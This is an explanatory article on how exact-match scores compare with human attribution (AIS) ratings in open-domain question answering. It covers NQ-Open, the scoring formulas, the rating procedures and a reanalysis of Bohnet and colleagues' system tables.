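# How Well Exact-Match Accuracy Tracks Human Judgements of Attribution in Open-Domain Question Answering

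## Open-domain question answering and the exact-match score

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering a factual question from a large body of text, such as all of Wikipedia, without being told which document contains the answer. Researchers have mostly scored it by comparing the text of a system's answer with one or more reference answers stored for each benchmark question. Exact match (EM) is the share of questions on which the system's answer is identical to a reference answer. Some systems now also return a passage with the answer, so people can read the passage and judge whether it supports the answer.

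An answer can score zero on exact match even when it is correct and the cited source supports it. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the search query "who does marge's voice on the simpsons". A system answered "Julie Kavner" and cited a Wikipedia paragraph about Kavner's role as Marge Simpson. The answer scored zero because the only stored reference answer was "Julie Deborah Kavner". Developers use such scores to choose between systems, and those who look only at exact match may discard the system whose answers a reader could most easily check.

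### Natural Questions and NQ-Open

The Kavner question comes from Natural Questions, a dataset that Google researchers collected over 2017 and 2018 from real Google search queries. For each query, an annotator looked at a Wikipedia page from the search results and marked a long answer, typically a paragraph, and a short answer, such as a name or a date, if the page had one. The people who typed the queries did not know the answers, unlike annotators for some other datasets, who write questions about a paragraph they have just read and so tend to leave hints in the wording.

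In this form the task was reading comprehension, since the system received the page along with the question. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, turned it into an open-domain test by removing the page. They kept only the questions with short answers and dropped answers of more than five tokens (roughly, words), because they thought these read more like excerpts than standard answers. The resulting dataset, now called NQ-Open, has a small set of reference answers for each question. It contains 79,168 questions for training, 8,757 for development and 3,610 for testing.

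Five annotators labelled each test question, whereas only one labelled each training question. Even with five annotators, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, counted an average of only 1.74 reference answers per test question. All five annotators were looking at the same page, and a page usually contains only one or two names for a thing. In an example from Si and colleagues, one annotator might highlight "Lenin" and another "Chairman Lenin", but neither was asked to add "Vladimir Ilyich Ulyanov". When the same researchers added every alias listed for the reference answers in Freebase, a large database of facts about named things, the average rose to 13.04.

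Even when given the same page, annotators often marked different strings. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) compared the five annotations of each NQ-Open test question pair by pair and found that the strings agreed 49.2% of the time. It attributes the disagreement largely to ambiguous questions. A careful annotator scored by exact match against one colleague's answers would therefore be marked correct about half the time. Pooling five annotators' answers helps, but *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021), a report on a contest that used this kind of data, acknowledges that five reference answers often omit correct ones.

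The lists of valid answers stay short partly because each further annotation means paying another person to read the page, and partly because dataset builders hire extra annotators mainly to catch mistakes. *TyDi QA-WANA* (2025), a dataset of 28,197 questions in languages of West Asia and North Africa, has one annotation for each training question and three for each development and test question. In one Azerbaijani example, the article did not contain the answer. One of the three annotators selected a plausible wrong answer, but the other two annotations kept it from counting. This kind of checking makes the stored answers more reliable but does not make the list of valid answers more complete.

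### How exact match and token F1 work

Exact match in its present form goes back to Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, the paper that introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. SQuAD is a reading-comprehension test: the system gets a paragraph and must pick out the stretch of text that answers the question. The official scoring script, a copy of which Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning code and models, keeps online, cleans up the system's answer and every reference answer in the same four steps:

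1. Put all letters in lower case.
2. Delete punctuation marks.
3. Remove the articles "a", "an" and "the".
4. Collapse each run of spaces into one and trim the ends.

The script then compares the cleaned answer with each cleaned reference answer in turn. The question scores 1 if any of them is identical and 0 otherwise, and a question that the system left unanswered also scores 0. The final figure is the average over all questions, as a percentage. For *n* questions, where *aᵢ* is the system's answer to question *i* and *Rᵢ* its set of reference answers:

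EM = (100 / *n*) × Σᵢ max over *r* in *Rᵢ* of [clean(*aᵢ*) = clean(*r*)]

The square brackets stand for 1 when the two strings are equal and 0 when they are not.

The clean-up removes only minor differences, such as a stray capital or a full stop. "7" and "seven" remain different strings, as do "Tim Cook" and "Timothy Donald Cook". Deleting punctuation can also keep two spellings from matching, because "s-block" becomes "sblock" while "s block" keeps its space. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) lists this pair among the correct answers that exact match rejects.

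Rajpurkar and colleagues reported a more lenient score beside exact match, the token F1. It treats each cleaned string as a bag of words and measures the overlap. Precision (*P*) is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the system's answer, and recall (*R*) is the number of shared words divided by the number in the reference answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

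If the strings share no word, F1 is 0. When a question has several reference answers, the script uses the highest F1, then averages over questions as before.

Suppose a question asks which crossing a parade used, and the reference answer is "the Harrow Street Bridge". A system answers "Harrow St. Bridge, London". The clean-up turns the reference into "harrow street bridge" and the system's answer into "harrow st bridge london". The strings differ, so exact match gives 0. They share two words, "harrow" and "bridge", so precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 0.57. The table compares this answer with two others.

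| System's answer | After clean-up | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Harrow Street bridge. | harrow street bridge | 1 | 1.00 |
| Harrow St. Bridge, London | harrow st bridge london | 0 | 0.57 |
| Harrow Street Tunnel | harrow street tunnel | 0 | 0.67 |

The tunnel is the wrong answer, but it gets a higher F1 than the correctly named bridge because F1 gives partial credit for shared words, regardless of their meaning. "Julie Kavner" also gets partial credit. Both words occur in the three-word reference answer, so precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.80.

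Exact match is strict even on SQuAD, as Rajpurkar and colleagues showed by scoring human answers. They treated the second human answer to each test question as a system's prediction and scored it against the remaining human answers. People got 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches arose because one person included words that another left out, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", and few came from real disagreement.

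Those people were all marking text in one known paragraph, which limits how an answer can be phrased. NQ-Open removes that limit. A system may draw on any page of Wikipedia, or only on what it learned in training, and may use any name for the answer that appears in those sources. The reference answers, however, still come from the single page that the annotators saw. Lee and colleagues still used the SQuAD-style comparison, and it became the standard score for the open-domain task.

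Some recent work still uses a list of accepted answers but replaces exact matching with a different comparison. *Return or Revise?* (2026) gives a large language model the question, the accepted aliases and the system's answer, and has it judge whether the answer means the same as one of the aliases. The model is instructed to accept abbreviations and different date formats but reject broader or narrower answers. "Julie Kavner" should pass such a judge. A correct answer whose meaning is missing from the list should still fail, so it still matters how annotators built these lists.

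### Three ways to produce a citation

In attributed question answering, as Bohnet and colleagues define it, a system receives a question and returns an answer string and a pointer to one paragraph in a fixed collection. Exact match and token F1 score only the string. Human raters use a scheme called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) to judge whether the paragraph fully supports the answer. How often exact-match scores and human ratings disagree depends partly on how the system finds its paragraph, and Bohnet and colleagues compared three designs.

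In a *retrieve-then-read* system, a retriever uses only the question to fetch a set of passages, up to 50 in these experiments. Some of the retrievers used BM25, a formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Others used a neural network that turns questions and passages into lists of numbers, which are compared to find the closest matches. A separate model then reads some or all of the passages and writes a short answer, and the system cites one passage as support.

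Systems of this design differ in how closely the citation is tied to the answer. In the unmodified system that raters scored highest, the model wrote its answer from the top-ranked passage alone and cited that passage. Other versions gave the model 50 passages and still cited the top-ranked one, though the answer might have come from any of the others. Some versions instead cited the highest-ranked passage that contained the answer string, but a passage can contain the string without supporting it as an answer. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the question is how many districts there are in Alabama and the reference answer is "seven", but the word also appears in a passage about Alabama being one of seven states that tax food in a certain way.

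In *post-hoc retrieval*, the system answers the question before it searches for a source. Bohnet and colleagues used PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They showed it 64 sample questions with their answers, and it answered the new question from memory. The system then combined the question and answer into a search query. In the best version, it looked through the top 50 passages and cited the highest-scoring one that contained the answer. Because the search can't change the answer, a better retriever can change the share of answers that raters find supported but not the exact-match score. A true answer can also get a useless citation, because the search missed the right paragraph or the collection has none.

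The remaining design, which Bohnet and colleagues call *LLM-as-retriever* (LLM stands for large language model), does not search the whole collection. They trained PaLM further to produce an answer and the address of a Wikipedia page. BM25, a word-matching formula, then picked one paragraph from that page as the citation. Even when the answer is right, the citation can be wrong because the model named an unhelpful page or because BM25 chose the wrong paragraph from a good one.

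### Agreement across systems and across questions

To say how well one score tracks another, researchers compute a correlation coefficient. Bohnet and colleagues used Pearson's. Let *xᵢ* be the exact match of system *i* and *yᵢ* the share of its answers that raters found supported, with x̄ and ȳ the averages over all systems:

*r* = Σ(*xᵢ* − x̄)(*yᵢ* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*xᵢ* − x̄)² × Σ(*yᵢ* − ȳ)²]

The numerator grows when systems that are above average on one score are also above average on the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means that the systems, plotted as points, fall on a rising straight line, and 0 means that no sloped line fits them better than a flat one. The coefficient depends on the size of the gaps between systems' scores, so when there are few systems, a single one far from the rest can shift it substantially.

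Kendall's coefficient, written τ, uses only the order. Take every pair of systems and ask whether both scores put the same one ahead. If *C* pairs agree, *D* pairs disagree and there are no ties:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Kendall's τ suits a reader who wants to know which system is better and cares little about the size of the difference. Kamalloo and colleagues used it to compare automatic metrics with human judgement on 12 systems that had answered 301 questions from NQ-Open. Exact match reached a τ of 0.23 and token F1 a τ of 0.37. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.23 means that exact match and the human judges agreed on which system was better in about 61 or 62 of every 100 pairs, compared with 50 expected by chance. The judges decided whether answers were correct, with the help of a search engine, but did not rate citations. The result therefore bears on exact match as a measure of correctness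 and only indirectly on whether sources support the answers.

Both coefficients can also be computed on single answers, and the results may be quite different. In the invented table below, three systems answer the same four questions. A 1 in the exact-match rows means the answer equals a reference answer, and a 1 in the other rows means raters found that the cited passage supports the answer.

| System | Score | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average |
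|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| A | Supported | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| B | Exact match | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| B | Supported | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| C | Exact match | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| C | Supported | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 75% |

Each system has the same average on both scores, so the system-level correlation is perfect, with Pearson's *r* and Kendall's τ both equal to 1. Yet the two scores agree on only 4 of the 12 answers, and the question-level correlation, Pearson's *r* over those 12 pairs of scores, is −0.33. Exact match therefore ranks these three systems correctly but is worse than guessing at picking out the supported answers.

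System averages can agree in this way because opposite errors cancel. In system B, exact match accepts two unsupported answers and rejects two supported ones, so the total is still correct. Errors in one direction matter less to a ranking if they affect all systems equally, but they distort it when they mostly affect one design, such as systems that answer from memory and so use names that the annotators' page did not contain.

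Bohnet and colleagues tried an automatic estimate of support that tracked human ratings closely across systems but much less closely across individual answers within a system. Their correlation of 0.45 between exact match and human-rated support is a Pearson coefficient across systems. It indicates how well exact match can replace human raters for comparing whole systems, but not how often the two agree on a given answer.

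## What human raters judge when they judge attribution

The human ratings behind the 0.45 correlation follow the AIS scheme, which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues describe in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2023). They designed it for any text in which a model makes statements about the world, including summaries and chatbot replies. Bohnet and colleagues used a 2021 version to rate short answers. A rater essentially puts "according to this source" in front of what the system wrote and decides whether the result is accurate.

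### The "according to" test

The test works only on what Rashkin and colleagues call a standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that a reader can understand knowing only the time at which to interpret it. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies, because a reader who knows the date can understand it. "He was 25 years old" does not, because the reader can't tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails, because it doesn't say when he was that age.

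Short answers are rarely complete statements, so the rater has to expand them. If the question is "which network is days of our lives on" and the answer is "NBC", the system has in effect claimed that *Days of Our Lives* is on NBC. Rashkin and colleagues call this expanded version an explicature, a paraphrase that is true under the same conditions as the original but makes sense without the surrounding conversation. In the Simpsons example, the explicature of "Julie Kavner" is "Julie Kavner does Marge's voice on *The Simpsons*".

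For the full definition, let *s* be a sentence from the system and *c* its context, which consists of the preceding conversation and a time *t*. Let *P* be the parts of some collection, such as paragraphs of Wikipedia, that the system cites. The sentence is attributable if all of the following hold:

1. The system provides *P* along with *s*.
2. The meaning of *s* in context *c* is clear.
3. The explicature of *s* is a standalone proposition, which excludes questions and commands.
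4. A "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, ..." completed with the explicature and interpreted at time *t*.

The generic hearer is an idealisation, and in practice a pool of raters stands in for one. The definition does not set a level of confidence, so two research teams could apply it correctly and still differ in strictness. The definition allows some inference. For example, Rashkin and colleagues accept a paragraph with Harrison's birth date and the release date of his first solo album as support for the claim that he was 25 when it came out, although the reader has to work out the age.

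### Two questions and a majority vote

Raters answer two yes-or-no questions and don't need to learn these definitions. A rater first sees the user's question and the system's response, without the source, and decides whether all of the response is understandable. If so, the rater then sees the source and decides whether it fully supports all of the information in the response. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source at the start was crucial for keeping raters strict. Raters who can see the source can work out what a vague "he" or "the band" refers to, and so accept a response that a user could not have understood.

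The source has to support every part of the response. In one example from the raters' instructions, the response says the New York subway opened in "late 1904". The source gives only the year, so the correct rating is "no".

Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, none with a background in linguistics, rated the items. They began with pilot batches of 50 to 100 items and explained every verdict in writing, and the researchers revised the instructions where those explanations revealed common mistakes. Five annotators rated each item, and the majority decided. By the end of the project, raters took an average of 73 seconds per item on the conversational question-answering tasks.

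Bohnet and colleagues also used the majority verdict of five trained raters, on 1,000 randomly chosen questions. An answer counts as supported only if the verdict on both questions is yes. With *hᵢ* equal to 1 when that happens for question *i* and 0 otherwise, a system's score over *n* questions is:

AIS = (100 / *n*) × Σᵢ *hᵢ*

Rashkin and colleagues leave out responses that raters could not interpret when they calculate the percentage, which can change the score a good deal. They tested a small version of T5, a Google language model, without training it for the task. Raters could interpret only 43% of its responses, but found 82.6% of those supported. Bohnet and colleagues would count all the responses, which lowers the score to about 36%.

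### What support does not guarantee

Rashkin and colleagues told raters to judge only whether the response represented the source accurately and to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy, so a supported answer can be false. For example, the *TREC 2006 Question Answering Track Guidelines* (2006), the rules for a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, note that early news reports may conflict on which country had the highest death toll from Hurricane Mitch. A report that named the wrong country would fully support the wrong answer. Bohnet and colleagues see an advantage in not judging truth, because factuality is hard to judge for all but the simplest questions, and a reader who has the source can decide how far to trust it.

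A supported response does not have to answer the question either. In one conversation from Rashkin and colleagues' study, the user asks in what era the British invasion in music happened. The system replies that the Beatles, the Rolling Stones and several other groups were at its forefront. The source contains almost exactly that sentence, so raters marked the response as supported, as their instructions required. Being supported and answering the question are more closely linked for the short answers in NQ-Open, because the rater combines the question and answer into one statement. If the user asks how many districts Alabama has and the answer is "seven", the source has to support the statement that Alabama has seven districts.

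Raters also find some reference answers unsupported. In another conversation from QReCC, a dataset that draws partly on Natural Questions, a user asks which musical has the song "You'll Never Walk Alone". The reference answer describes it as a show tune from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The passage paired with that answer is about Liverpool football club and mentions the song and the musical but not the year, and raters marked the answer as unsupported. A system that reproduced this reference word for word would score 1 on exact match and 0 on AIS. Overall, raters found 87.8% of QReCC's interpretable reference answers supported.

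The rating also doesn't measure where the model got its answer. Rashkin and colleagues trained two sizes of T5 on QReCC but withheld the source document when the models generated their responses. Raters still found that the document supported 25.2% of the smaller model's interpretable responses and 21.8% of the larger one's. Versions that received the document reached 87.9% and 87.2%. The models without the document may have been trained on similar text, but they did not take their supported answers from the document the raters saw.

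In post-hoc retrieval, the system looks for a passage only after it has answered, so the passage plays no part in producing the answer. Bohnet and colleagues replaced the passages cited by their best post-hoc system with ones picked by AutoAIS, an automatic estimate of support. The human-rated attribution score rose from 55.6% to 59.0%, although the answers stayed the same. The better passages help readers check the answers but don't show why the model gave them.

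### Contradiction and missing evidence

A "no" from the raters doesn't tell a developer what went wrong with a citation. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, introduced a framework called AttrScore that divides failures into two kinds. Its three labels apply to a question, an answer and a single cited source:

- *Attributable*: the source fully supports the answer.
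- *Extrapolatory*: the source lacks the information needed to validate the answer.
- *Contradictory*: the answer contradicts information in the source.

In one example, a search engine gives Germany's unemployment rate for 2020 as 4.31% but cites a page that gives it as 3.81%, which is a contradiction. In another, the engine reports a price of $6.34 for a gallon of petrol in California, but the quoted part of the source gives only the national average, so the answer is extrapolatory, though it may well be true.

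The labels also separate cases that AIS treats alike. "Late 1904" for the subway would be extrapolatory, because the source neither confirms nor rules out the later months. In another example from the AIS instructions, six basketball players are said to have won an award four times each, but according to the source only two of them did and the others won it three times. This would be contradictory. A reader who follows the citation will find the mistake about the award, but can't learn the month from the subway source.

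Applying the labels still takes judgement. Yue and colleagues marked an answer as contradictory because it gave the average salary of an Amazon software engineer as $131,930, while the cited page gave $132,147. Another rater might have accepted the $217 difference. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the categories can blur in complex cases, which they consider very rare. Like AIS, their scheme does not measure whether the answer responds to the question.

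### The TREC labels

Assessors were separating correct answers from supported ones two decades before Bohnet and colleagues. From 1999, NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) ran a question-answering track in which systems searched a large collection of documents. For each factual question, a system returned an answer string and the identifier of a document that supported it. By 2002 the string had to consist of "nothing more or less than an answer", as Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track*, puts it. Assessors in those years gave each answer one of four marks:

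- *Wrong*: the string gives no correct answer, or it is not "responsive".
- *Unsupported*: a correct answer is there, but the cited document does not bear it out.
- *Inexact*: the answer is correct and the document supports it, but the string includes extra material or leaves part of the answer out.
- *Right*: the string is a correct answer and nothing else, and the document supports it.

"Responsive" covered part of what raters now call relevance. An answer had to include its units, so "20" was not responsive when the correct answer was "$20". A question about the Taj Mahal had to be answered with facts about the monument, not the casino of the same name.

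Under these marks, exact match and AIS can disagree in both directions. An answer that equals the reference answer passes exact match but fails AIS if the document doesn't support it. If an answer has a few extra words, it fails exact match but can pass AIS, provided the document supports the whole answer, including the extra words.

For several years TREC also accepted answers that were not true if the document supported them. *Overview of the TREC 2006 Question Answering Track* (Dang, Lin and Kelly, 2006) gives the example of "Who is the President of the United States?" The answer "Ronald Reagan" counted as correct with a document from 1987, even if more recent documents supported "George Bush". In 2006, after adding questions about news events, the organisers split the old "right" mark into two. An answer was *locally correct* if its document supported it but a later document in the collection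 contradicted it, and *globally correct* if no later document did. Only globally correct answers earned credit. AIS is closer to the older rule, since a rater sees the cited source and no other documents that might contradict it.

### How good a yardstick the ratings are

Rashkin and colleagues measured agreement between raters in two main ways. One is the share of rater pairs who gave the same verdict on an item. The other is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

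α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

| Material rated | Interpretable: pairs agreeing | Interpretable: α | Supported: pairs agreeing | Supported: α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational answers (QReCC) | 96% | 0.91 | 89% | 0.76 |
| Chat about Wikipedia topics (Wizard of Wikipedia) | 93% | 0.60 | 88% | 0.79 |
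| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 80% | 0.46 | 89% | 0.69 |
| Descriptions of tables (ToTTo) | 95% | 0.84 | 92% | 0.74 |

The QReCC row is the closest to open-domain question answering. Its raters disagreed about support in 11% of pairs, compared with roughly 46% expected by chance. All the raters were native speakers of Indian English judging English text, so the figures don't cover raters working in different languages, who can disagree about the same passage.

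A majority vote of five can correct raters' independent mistakes, but it cannot remove habits they share. If every rater were equally accurate and all mistakes were independent, agreement of 89% would imply that each rater was right about 94% of the time, and the majority would be wrong on only about two items in a thousand. Two of the researchers rated 50 of the QReCC answers themselves and settled on joint verdicts. Individual raters agreed with these verdicts on support only 78% of the time, with an alpha of 0.54. Where the source or the response was vague, the raters tended to be lenient and the researchers critical.

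Most of these disagreements about QReCC answers concerned names. One response credits John Mayer with founding a charity, but the supporting sentence in the passage has only "mayer". The raters accepted the attribution and the researchers did not, although the next sentence mentions that the charity auctions "john mayer items", which would be enough for many readers to identify him. In a similar case about an award to Ann Veneman, the passage has only "she" and "veneman", and three of the five raters rejected the attribution, so one changed vote would have reversed the result.

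Rashkin and colleagues accept that raters will draw on what they know about the world, and mostly let them decide how much of it to use. NIST was more specific about dates. Its assessors could use the order of the months and the days of the week, and could work out a date with a calendar. A document dated August 13, 2000, containing the words "the Kursk sank Saturday", therefore supported August 12 as the date the submarine sank.

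The AIS instructions let raters flag an item if the source is too short or unclear to judge, such as a passage about a golf event that does not name the event. The score leaves out flagged ratings, so flagging this passage does not lower the score, even though the citation would be about as useless to a user as an unsupported one.

Partial support is less of a problem in NQ-Open than in summaries because most short answers make a single claim, but lists are an exception. Bohnet and colleagues illustrate their task with a question about the order of Netflix's Marvel shows, which a system answers with six titles. The cited paragraph gives the years in which each show ran, but *Daredevil* and *Jessica Jones* both began in 2015. A strict rater could say that the paragraph doesn't establish which came first, while another might accept the order in which it lists them as enough evidence. If the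 majority agrees with the strict rater, the whole answer scores zero, just as an invented answer would.

Rashkin and colleagues tested whether a finer scale would help. They gave 200 news summaries to new, untrained raters under the original design and three variants, one of which replaced yes and no with five grades from "fully" to "not at all" attributable. The researchers had also rated 50 of the summaries themselves. The raters' majority verdict matched theirs on 27 of these under the original design and on 31 with five grades, when only the top grade counted as a yes. That difference could be due to chance. All four designs put the summarisation models in the same order, so raters who are unreliable on single items can apparently still rank systems consistently, at least when the systems differ enough.

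The published margins of error are too narrow for comparing systems with similar scores. Bohnet and colleagues report a standard error of 1.5 percentage points for their best unmodified system, which scored 65.5%. Drawing 1,000 questions at random would by itself produce an error of that size, since √(0.655 × 0.345 / 1000) is about 0.015. The margin therefore doesn't account for any leniency the raters share.

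## How closely the two scores agree across systems

Bohnet and colleagues used questions from the Natural Questions validation set that also appear in NQ-Open. Systems could cite any paragraph from a snapshot of Wikipedia dated 13 October 2021, three or four years after annotators had marked the reference answers. With 1,000 rated questions per system, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so two systems have to differ by roughly four points on AIS for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance.

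### The systems and their scores

The main comparison covers twelve retrieve-then-read systems and eight post-hoc systems, most of which differ from a neighbour in a single component. The retrieve-then-read systems used either BM25 or a neural retriever called GTR, in its public version or with further training on Natural Questions. Fusion-in-Decoder, a model that can combine many passages, then wrote the answer. The table gives the number of passages this model received per question in training and when answering, and how the system chose its citation. "Top" means the top-ranked passage, and "match" means the highest-ranked of 50 passages that contained the answer string. A dash means raters did not score the system.

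| System | Retriever | Passages in training | Passages read | Citation | EM | AutoAIS | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTR-1 | BM25 | 1 | 1 | top | 27.7 | 16.6 | – |
| RTR-2 | BM25 | 50 | 1 | top | 20.2 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| RTR-3 | BM25 | 50 | 50 | top | 45.6 | 16.1 | – |
| RTR-4 | BM25 | 50 | 50 | match | 45.6 | 42.9 | 48.5 |
| RTR-5 | GTR, public | 1 | 1 | top | 40.0 | 47.2 | – |
| RTR-6 | GTR, public | 50 | 1 | top | 38.9 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
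| RTR-7 | GTR, public | 50 | 50 | top | 52.9 | 41.9 | – |
| RTR-8 | GTR, public | 50 | 50 | match | 52.9 | 59.3 | 60.0 |
| RTR-9 | GTR, trained | 1 | 1 | top | 46.0 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| RTR-10 | GTR, trained | 50 | 1 | top | 41.1 | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| RTR-11 | GTR, trained | 50 | 50 | top | 53.3 | 50.1 | 51.0 |
| RTR-12 | GTR, trained | 50 | 50 | match | 53.3 | 64.1 | 63.3 |

The post-hoc systems differ partly in how they chose the 64 sample questions for PaLM. Some used the same random samples for every question, while others used BM25 to find the 64 samples in the full training set that were most similar to each question.

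| System | Retriever | Samples | Citation | EM | AutoAIS | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-1 | BM25 | similar | top | 49.5 | 42.8 | 47.8 |
| Post-2 | BM25 | similar | match | 49.5 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| Post-3 | BM25 | random | top | 39.5 | 39.9 | 46.9 |
| Post-4 | BM25 | random | match | 39.5 | 41.9 | 48.6 |
| Post-5 | GTR | similar | top | 49.5 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| Post-6 | GTR | similar | match | 49.5 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
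| Post-7 | GTR | random | top | 39.5 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
| Post-8 | GTR | random | match | 39.5 | 50.1 | 51.9 |

Bohnet and colleagues rated three more systems. The best LLM-as-retriever system reached 50.1 on exact match, but raters found only 46.0% of its answers supported. The other two were versions of RTR-10 and Post-6 that used AutoAIS to choose passages. The RTR-10 version scored 53.3 on exact match and 71.4 on AIS, and the Post-6 version scored 49.5 on exact match and 59.0 on AIS.

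Leaving those two variants aside, raters scored RTR-10 highest, although nine of the other fifteen rated systems in the tables beat it on exact match. RTR-10's reader has about 3 billion parameters, compared with PaLM's 540 billion. A developer choosing by exact match alone would face a tie between RTR-11 and RTR-12, even though one has far fewer supported answers than the other.

Bohnet and colleagues call their correlation of 0.45 between exact match and AIS modest. For AutoAIS and AIS they report 0.96.

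### The same answers with different citations

RTR-11 and RTR-12 use the same retriever and reader, so they give the same answers and both score 53.3 on exact match. They differ only in their choice of citation, which exact match does not measure. Raters found 51.0% of RTR-11's answers supported and 63.3% of RTR-12's, a gap of 12.3 points that is more than five times its standard error.

Two other pairs in the table also differ only in how the cited passage is chosen, but only AutoAIS is available for both systems in each pair. Looking for a passage that contains the answer, instead of citing the top-ranked one, raises AutoAIS from 41.9 to 59.3 with the public version of GTR and from 16.1 to 42.9 with BM25. The choice of citation seems to matter more when the retriever is weaker, presumably because the reader model is less likely to have used the top-ranked passage.

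The post-hoc systems form two groups of four, and the systems within each group give identical answers. AIS ranges from 47.8 to 55.6 in the group that used similar samples and from 46.9 to 51.9 in the group that used random samples. Most of the improvement comes from combining GTR with a search for the answer string, since either change alone adds less than two points.

### Different answers with the same citation

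Other pairs keep the citation fixed and change the answer. RTR-9 and RTR-10 both read only the top-ranked passage and cite it, but the reader in RTR-9 was trained with one passage per question and the reader in RTR-10 with 50. Training with 50 passages lowers exact match from 46.0 to 41.1 and raises AIS from 58.7 to 65.5, a gain of about three standard errors. In the corresponding BM25 and public GTR pairs, exact match drops by 7.5 and 1.1 points, and AutoAIS rises by 7.1 and 6.0.

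Bohnet and colleagues do not explain the pattern, but the difference in training is a plausible reason. A single retrieved passage often lacks the reference answer, so a reader trained on one passage must learn to produce some answers from memory. A reader trained on 50 passages can learn to copy the answer, because it is usually in one of them. When this reader is later given only one passage, it may copy an answer that the passage supports, whether or not it matches the reference answer.

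Giving the reader more passages can raise exact match while lowering AIS. RTR-11 reads 50 passages, while RTR-10 reads only the one it cites, and both cite the top-ranked passage. The extra passages raise exact match by 12.2 points but lower AIS by 14.5, because many of the additional answers come from passages that the system does not cite. RTR-12 recovers most of the lost AIS by looking for a better citation. It scores 63.3 on AIS and RTR-10 scores 65.5, a difference that could be due to chance. RTR-10 may not be the better system, but it scores 12.2 points below RTR-12 on exact match without a visibly lower AIS.

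Exact match and AIS diverge even more clearly when the choice of samples for PaLM changes. Replacing random samples with similar ones raises exact match from 39.5 to 49.5 in every post-hoc configuration. AIS rises only from 48.6 to 49.1 between Post-4 and Post-2, and by 0.9, 2.0 and 3.7 points in the other three comparisons. The average AIS gain is less than two points, and no single gain is clearly larger than chance would produce. Similar questions may have shown PaLM how annotators phrase answers, such as whether they give a full date or only a year. Matching that phrasing would raise exact match without making the answers easier to support. Some of the new answers may also have been correct where the old ones were wrong, but the retriever failed to find a supporting passage. The larger gains with GTR fit that explanation, though they are too uncertain to establish it.

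The two scores rank retrievers in the same order. Among the systems that read one passage after training on 50, exact match rises from 20.2 with BM25 to 38.9 with public GTR and 41.1 with trained GTR, while AIS rises from 26.0 to 53.8 and 65.5. The systems that read 50 passages and search for a matching citation also rank in the same order on both scores. A better retriever helps the reader find an answer and also supplies a better passage to cite, which accounts for much of the positive correlation in the study.

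### Recalculating the correlation

The coefficients below are recalculated from the 16 systems in the two published tables that have human ratings. They differ from the published figure of 0.45.

| Systems included | Number | EM and AIS | AutoAIS and AIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with human ratings | 16 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| All except RTR-2 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Retrieve-then-read only | 8 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
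| Retrieve-then-read except RTR-2 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Post-hoc only | 8 | 0.33 | 0.92 |

Bohnet and colleagues do not list the systems behind their coefficient. Adding the LLM-as-retriever system and the two variants that used AutoAIS brings the number of systems to 19 and the correlation to 0.67, still well above the published 0.45. However, the square of 0.67 is 0.45. For AutoAIS, 17 systems have both scores, and the square of their correlation is 0.96, which also matches the published figure. A squared correlation, usually written *R*², is the share of the variation in one score that can be predicted from the other using a straight line. The paper calls both figures Pearson coefficients but may have reported *R*² instead, though the match could be a coincidence.

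Whichever figure is right, it depends heavily on RTR-2, which combined the weakest retriever with a reader that saw only one passage. RTR-2 scores far below the others on both measures, and leaving it out lowers the correlation from 0.68 to 0.25. Leaving out RTR-10 instead, which has the highest AIS, raises the correlation to 0.80. Among the retrieve-then-read systems, exact match separates RTR-2 from the rest but has almost no linear relation to AIS among the other seven.

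Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found the same problem in machine translation, in *Tangled up in BLEU*. Across 22 English–German systems, an automatic score called YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings, but this fell to −0.01 after they removed two outlying systems. They propose identifying outliers using the median human score and the typical distance from it, since a single extreme system has little effect on either. They discard systems more than 2.5 of these distances from the median. Here, RTR-2 is 5.4 of these distances below the median, but RTR-10 and RTR-12 also fail the test, at 3.4 and 2.9 above it. Removing all three leaves a correlation of 0.34 between the two scores.

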